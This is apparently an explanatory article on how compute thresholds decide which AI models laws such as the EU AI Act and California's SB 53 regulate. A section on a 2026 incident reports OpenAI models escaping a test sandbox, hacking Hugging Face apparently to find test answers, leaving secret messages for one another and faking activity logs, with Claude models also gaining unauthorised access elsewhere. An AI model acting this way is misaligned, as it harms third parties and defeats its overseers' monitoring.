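# Oversight of AI systems that need little training compute or keep learning after release

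## How training compute became the test for which models are regulated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments have used it to select models for special oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. This kind of fixed limit, called a compute threshold, suits models that get their abilities from one very large and expensive computation and stay more or less unchanged while in use. It may suit other systems less well, particularly those that become capable with little compute and those that keep learning after release.

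### From training to release

The models these laws address are large collections of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement. The weights are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. To train a language model, a program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the one that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of these words and fragments, which engineers call tokens.

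Developers usually train a model in two stages, then freeze its weights, test the frozen model and release it. The first stage, pre-training, uses a broad mass of data and takes most of the computation in development. The second, fine-tuning, consists of shorter rounds of training on narrower material, such as worked examples or human ratings of the model's answers. After release, the model only produces answers, a process known as inference, and normally nothing a user types alters the weights. A single answer takes far less computation than training did, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that a widely used model's answers can together take several orders of magnitude more compute than its training.

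This order is convenient for a regulator because frozen weights are a definite object, and the public gets the same model that was tested.

### Counting the operations

One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

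Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For most large language models a rule of thumb will do:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per weight for each token. The model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out how to correct that weight takes about four more operations.

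Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, between three and four times the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B is close to this example. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put its pre-training at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

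A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for the Llama model, each with a peak close to 10^15 FLOP per second. If such a cluster averaged 40 per cent of its peak (the usual range is 20 to 60), it would take about 64 days to perform the 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the example.

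Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts either method and asks developers for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. That is accurate enough to tell a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, but an estimate for a model near the threshold could fall on either side of it.

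Deciding which compute to count is harder than measuring it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to report a new total each time. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model), if done before deployment. The Commission's annex excludes failed experiments. When a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the annex also excludes the compute used to train the parent, so a small model can gain some of a large one's ability without most of the compute behind that ability counting toward its total.

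### Why the count says something about ability

Total training compute is informative because of scaling laws, which are empirical regularities relating compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data. When researchers increase parameters and data in suitable proportion, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower losses. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than a sudden change in the model. They may be right, but for many dangerous tasks the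 all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Compute also predicts a model's average performance across many tasks better than its performance on any one of them, which is awkward for a regulator worried about a few specific abilities, such as help with biological weapons.

### Why regulators chose compute

The United States brought the first compute threshold into force in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order set a reporting requirement at 10^26 operations. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU followed in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have since enacted laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

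*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Regulators want to scrutinize dangerous models, but nobody can measure a model's danger in advance. A threshold that covers too many models imposes needless duties on developers of relatively benign ones, a problem that the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises. A threshold that covers too few misses the models the law was written to regulate.

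Besides its link with ability, training compute had the advantage that developers know it early. A run that occupies thousands of chips for months needs a budget and a plan, and the plan includes the numbers of parameters and tokens used to calculate compute. Ability can't be tested until a model exists, but because compute is known earlier, the law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

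Training compute is also hard to hide or manipulate. With the same methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, but can often lower a model's score on a published test without losing much real ability. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so an outsider could check a declared total without seeing how the model works. This advantage is still partly theoretical. Erben and colleagues conclude that thorough verification, especially detecting undeclared training runs, is likely to remain limited without new legal powers or international agreements.

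Finally, a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the compute for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, more than most universities and start-ups can spend. This protection weakens as chips become cheaper. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers. He said leading models use about 100 times that much compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

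### A filter and not a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler set out the standard version of the view that compute should serve only as an "initial filter" in a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. The last correlation is especially loose, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

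They therefore argue that a crude measure may trigger light duties that a regulator can later lift, namely notifying the authorities, evaluating the model and assessing its risks. Decisions about which safeguards a model finally needs should rest on better evidence, mainly tests of what it can do. They cite as a precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act uses the number of users to identify which platforms to examine, rather than as a measure of harm.

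If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold in this two-stage screening, the evaluation will show that it is harmless, and the developer will have lost some time and money. But if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the screening misses it because no evaluation follows. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they look to other rules to address part of the problem.

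Critics disputed the link between compute and capability. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of the company's research lab. It argues that better data, new model designs and improvements after pre-training all raise ability without a matching rise in training compute. Its evidence includes small models that outperform large ones, such as Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, which beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. In the European Commission's annex, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model used more compute because it processed eleven times as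 many tokens. Cohere's broader point, that methods and data matter as well as compute, still holds.

Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to loosen gradually, but they doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model overtake others with ten or a hundred times its compute. In 2024 fine-tuning typically used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the training compute for its R1 reasoning model in the stages after pre-training. They write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened and that the boundary between training and deployment "is rapidly dissolving". The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise found that gains come increasingly from work after the main training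 run, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best proxy available before deployment, but they would use it to find the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, and no longer to track a fixed level of ability.

### The argument for a gap

The case that compute-based laws would miss some dangerous systems has four premises:

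1. Special duties attach to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed line.
2. A model can reach dangerous capability below that line.
3. Capability that a system gains after release does not count towards the line, or counts only late.
4. Tests done before release stop describing a system that goes on changing in use.

If all four hold, some dangerous systems would escape oversight, but there can be a problem even if not all of them do. A capable model trained with less compute than the threshold would escape even if it never learned anything after release. A model far above the threshold that learns in use would still be regulated, but the test results on file would describe an earlier version of it. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other. Lowering the threshold, for instance, would cover more models but wouldn't change when they are tested.

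The premise about the fixed compute threshold holds without qualification only where compute is the sole criterion for regulating a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The argument for a gap also depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to show regulators the most advanced models of the moment, the rule has not failed when a model reaches last year's level with less compute. The argument assumes the more demanding purpose of catching every model with a given dangerous ability. That ability can become less dangerous as defences improve, so "dangerous" in the second premise does not mean a fixed test score.

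*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference. Ansari suggests, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. A model that performs better because it has more time for each answer has not learned anything, and it loses the gain when the extra inference compute is removed. A system that stores what it has learned in notes, memory or weights keeps the gain for the next task. Premise 3 covers both kinds of gain after release, but only lasting gains accumulate and so can move a system steadily further from the version its developer tested.

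Only evidence can show how much a system must change after release before its earlier tests stop being useful. An assistant that remembers a user's preferred spelling has changed since its release, but no one would want to test it again for that.

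## Which models current laws cover

The threshold of 10^26 operations in American state law began as an interim figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, to be used until the Commerce Department defined which models companies had to report on. The order also set an interim threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of adversarial safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release the models.

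The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market had exceeded 10^26 at the time, and it sees no strong technical basis for the compute thresholds now in force. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to exceed 10^26 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. California adopted the general threshold later that year but not the lower one for biology, and New York and Illinois followed.

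### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has them.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that a planned training run will cross it. It may argue in the notice that its model is an exception. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the developer must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the category and the developer must meet all of its requirements.

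The presumption mainly determines who has to produce the evidence. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Below that threshold, the Commission can still designate a model on other grounds, but it has to find the model and make the case. A company with a weak model above the threshold has good reason to hand over its test results, while one with a strong model below it may prefer not to disclose them.

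The EU AI Act also places lighter duties on developers of all general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. These duties do not include testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

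The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, so its drafters expected the number to go out of date.

### California's fixed line

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. Compute that the developer later uses to fine-tune the model also counts. The threshold applies regardless of how capable the model is, and the law has no procedure for rebutting the classification.

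The law covers a model only if it meets the definition of "foundation model" as well as the compute threshold. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised model for designing proteins would probably fall outside that definition, however much compute its training used. Biden's order set its lower compute threshold for a similar kind of model.

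A "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, so the duties can apply before a model is finished. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before or at release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

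SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it will do if so, but the developer sets those capability thresholds itself. No state official tests the model or approves its release. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing how it works while government bodies check their claims. The report says the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into practice include which companies the law should cover.

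The civil penalties apply only to the large developers. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A start-up that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to report a critical incident, but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

The framework that SB 53 requires applies only to a large developer's frontier models. If a company trains one model with 10^27 operations and another with 10^24, it needs a framework only for the larger one. SB 53 encourages incident reports for the smaller model but does not require them. Its whistleblower protections are broader and cover staff who manage safety risks at a frontier developer when they report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, regardless of training compute.

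The legislature knew that the threshold would leave out some dangerous models. In its findings, it wrote that it aimed to track "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may then call for further legislation. A capable model below 10^26 would therefore not show that SB 53 had failed at its purpose, though it would be a reason for further legislation.

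A fixed compute threshold can also stop serving that purpose by covering too many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If the projections are right, many of the models above the threshold in 2030 will no longer be near the frontier.

Changing the number takes a new statute. According to a California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version of the bill let the Attorney General update the related definition of "large developer" by regulation. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and send recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027.

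### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally used a different definition. A frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Act also covered models made by distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the larger model was a frontier model and the compute for the smaller one cost more than $5 million.

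According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original definition with California's, removing the cost test and the provision on distilled models.

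Dropping the cost test widened the law. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run at 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, which implies that a model could have passed the original compute threshold and still been exempt because it cost too little to train. Removing the distillation provision narrowed the law, which matters more for the argument about a gap. It was the only provision in the three state laws written for models that get their capabilities from compute spent on another model. California's definition does not add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, so a distilled model trained with 10^24 operations is now well outside the law's coverage.

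New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act and has broad power to make rules. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS also notes that both states regulate only model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well.

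Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states. Its main addition is a yearly compliance audit by an independent auditor, which developers with more than $500 million in revenue must commission. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement a first among the states. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own safety framework, but the audits don't cover models outside the law's scope.

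Three states use the same compute threshold, which makes compliance simpler but avoidance more worthwhile. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that SB 53 creates a regulatory cliff, with companies choosing to stop training just short of 10^26 operations. A developer that did so would lose little capability, since scaling laws predict almost the same loss at 0.99 × 10^26 operations as at 1.01 × 10^26. But a company already training at several times the threshold would end up with a noticeably weaker model if it cut back enough to fall below it.

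### South Korea and the proposals in Congress

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. Those developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Because the threshold is in a decree rather than the Act, the government can revise it without a vote in the National Assembly.

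| Law | Threshold | Unit regulated | Main duties | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The model, through the company developing it | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | The general-purpose model, through its developer | Notify, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | European Commission, by delegated act |
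| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The foundation model, through its developer; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on each model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Legislature; the Department of Financial Services makes rules under the Act |
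| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Legislature |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | The AI system, through its developer | Manage risks over the life cycle, monitor and respond to incidents | Government, by decree |

The first premise of the argument for a gap is that special duties apply to models above a fixed compute threshold. This is almost exactly true of the American state laws. It is also true in South Korea, though the government could change that by amending the decree. In the EU, models usually come under the special duties by crossing the threshold, but weaker models above it can be exempted, and stronger models below it can be added through a slower process.

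The United States has no comparable federal statute. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would use the same 10^26 definition as the states, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Adopting it would apply that threshold nationwide, but the same models would still fall below it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had also proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law.

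A federal definition could change California's law even if Congress did not override the state's rules. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the state law's purposes allow. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

About six months after SB 53 took effect, the first major incident showed how much the law's effect depends on its other provisions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and was running the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the open internet. The models escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The public broadcaster KQED reported in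 *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own testing.

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. It also reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' infrastructure.

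At the hearing, on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. It is unclear from the reported remark whether he meant the compute line or the harm that an incident must cause. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was also unclear when she said at the hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" for an incident report when the law passed. The hearing paper lists both the compute line and the harm conditions without singling out either. KQED pointed to the harm conditions and to an exclusion for safety evaluations.

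The text of SB 53 makes the harm conditions the more likely explanation. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The OpenAI models carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which the definition lists, but no published account describes injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

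There is less evidence that the models fell below the law's compute threshold. The hearing paper gives no training compute for either model, so it cannot show that they used less than 10^26 operations. Bauer-Kahan's remark makes little sense as a claim about compute, because Grok 3 had crossed the threshold seven months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That complaint depends on the law covering those models. It does not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol also crossed the threshold, but the law's harm conditions would have excluded the incident even if it did.

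The state could have reached a different answer under another provision of SB 53, which requires a report when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The provision applies even if no harm has occurred, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, it found that the OpenAI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

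Faking logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The statute's exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, so KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it said it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, which the law leaves first to the company that would have to report itself. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI should have reported. Snow gave his view before the investigators published, but the Office held to a similar position afterwards, telling Mission Local in September that the law does not oblige AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents.

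If the harm conditions excluded the incident, a lower compute threshold would not have changed that. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He later signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold and has a narrower reporting duty than SB 1047.

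OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. One expert told the magazine that the costs of such a rule could also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. California's own proposals, which the governor announced on 18 November, include wider incident reporting.

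## How falling compute needs move capable models below the line

A compute threshold stays fixed while training methods improve. If developers learn to reach a given ability with a tenth of the compute, a model that once needed 10^26 operations will need only 10^25, and the American state laws will no longer cover it, even though it is just as capable. The argument for a gap in oversight depends on compute needs falling faster than legislators can revise the threshold.

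### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a training method yields per unit of compute. It rises when researchers find a better network design, better data or a better way of adjusting the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes it from the price performance of hardware, which is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cheaper chips put more models above a threshold of 10^26 operations because more companies can afford that much compute, while better algorithms let a model of a given ability fall below the threshold because it needs less compute to train.

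If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the compute needed for a fixed ability halves at regular intervals:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

The compute needed after time t is C0 / 2^(t/h), where C0 is the compute needed today and h is the halving time. With a halving time of 8 months, the requirement falls to a quarter after 16 months and a tenth after about 27 months, or 3.3 halving times. An ability that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 would then take 10^25 by March 2029.

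Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every 8 months, a 2.83-fold reduction each year. Their estimate became the usual reference point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the cumulative gain they found as 22,000 times. Later estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3 to 60 times, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

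| Reduction in compute per year | Halving time | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 times (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 10 times (for illustration) | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60 times (highest estimate cited) | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

A legislature that reviews its threshold every year has time to act at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest, the compute requirement falls tenfold between California's annual reviews.

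The estimates differ partly because researchers can measure progress in two ways, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares. One is to fix a level of capability and look for models that reach it with less compute than any earlier model. The other is to fix a compute budget, compare models within a factor of about 1.4 of it, and measure how much they improve each year. A regulator who wants to know when a capability will require less compute than a fixed threshold needs the first method. However, that method relies on a small number of record-setting models, and companies often keep their training compute secret.

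*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a deeper objection to using a single halving time. It argues that much of the measured gain depends on the size of the training run, because some innovations save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones. Two such innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, though the paper describes its evidence for this as extrapolated. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The second was a better balance between parameters and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. The compute budgets of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year, so the savings from these two changes would have kept growing even without new inventions.

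If that is right, the formula describes past large models better than it predicts future small ones. This should not reassure legislators much, because savings that grow with scale are largest for training runs near the laws' compute thresholds. But the same savings are then less likely to bring frontier abilities within reach of a small cluster soon.

Limits on compute would not necessarily stop the search for better methods, either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half would still have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year,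 so future ones may be harder to develop with little compute.

Newer data suggest that progress in pre-training has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. These rates can't be converted into a new halving time, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute.

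An estimate of efficiency based on pre-training loss alone also leaves out gains from later stages of training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pre-training loss of 0.279, but later training raised their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. These figures come from an essay by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported in Chinese by 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

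### Claude models trained below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute his company uses. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that many took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

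In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). This is the best single piece of evidence that leading models can fall below the American line, because it comes from a developer that knows the figures, concerns a model people were using at the time, and departs from what the company had expected.

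The post doesn't give a total for any model or say which models fell below the line. "Most" of a year's releases could be mainly the smaller and cheaper ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that, under this wording, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. He guessed that some versions of Opus, the next size down, had used less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) contains the exchange and also reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the stages after pre-training.

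That clarification matters because California counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute. But McCandlish did not explain whether his figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts, or the compute used to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned, which the EU does not count.

The numerical precision of an operation also affects the comparison. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) calculated the cost of a run on H100 chips using 8-bit numbers, a coarse format in which each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 an hour. In the more precise 16-bit format, the same chip runs at about half the speed, so the same number of operations would cost about twice as much. If a threshold counts both kinds of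 operation equally, a company that trains in 16-bit will have a lower compute total than a rival that rents the same number of chips for the same time and trains in 8-bit.

It is also unclear whether any model below the line is dangerous in the way the argument for a gap requires. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Legislators plainly had models with that ability in mind. But Nesov thinks Mythos may have used more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it did. The public evidence thus shows that some very capable models are below the line and that at least one model has dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that any dangerous model is below the line.

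McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 line for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. But the models in that incident belonged to OpenAI, and he said in the same post that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures. His remark is therefore no reason to think that the compute line, rather than the law's harm conditions, left the break-in unregulated.

Kaplan's essay went further than McCandlish's post, arguing that even a developer that put no limit on its own pace of research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards good results. Much of that compute is not counted in a finished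 model's total. The European Commission's guidelines, for instance, exclude failed experiments. So a company could use more compute every year while the total that counts under the law stayed the same.

### Distillation

A developer can also keep a capable model below the line by building on one that is already above it. In distillation, the developer sends many prompts to a capable model (the teacher), records the answers, and trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. A developer that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, which show how close the alternatives were. The student needs less compute to reach a similar level because it learns from worked solutions instead of extracting the same skill from raw text.

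Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators assume distillation and similar forms of reuse cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. With a tenfold adjustment, a student model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would count as using 2 × 10^26, and California's law would cover it. They suggest assuming a smaller saving, of 20 to 76 per cent, when a developer enlarges an existing model and continues to train it. They warn that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure the savings.

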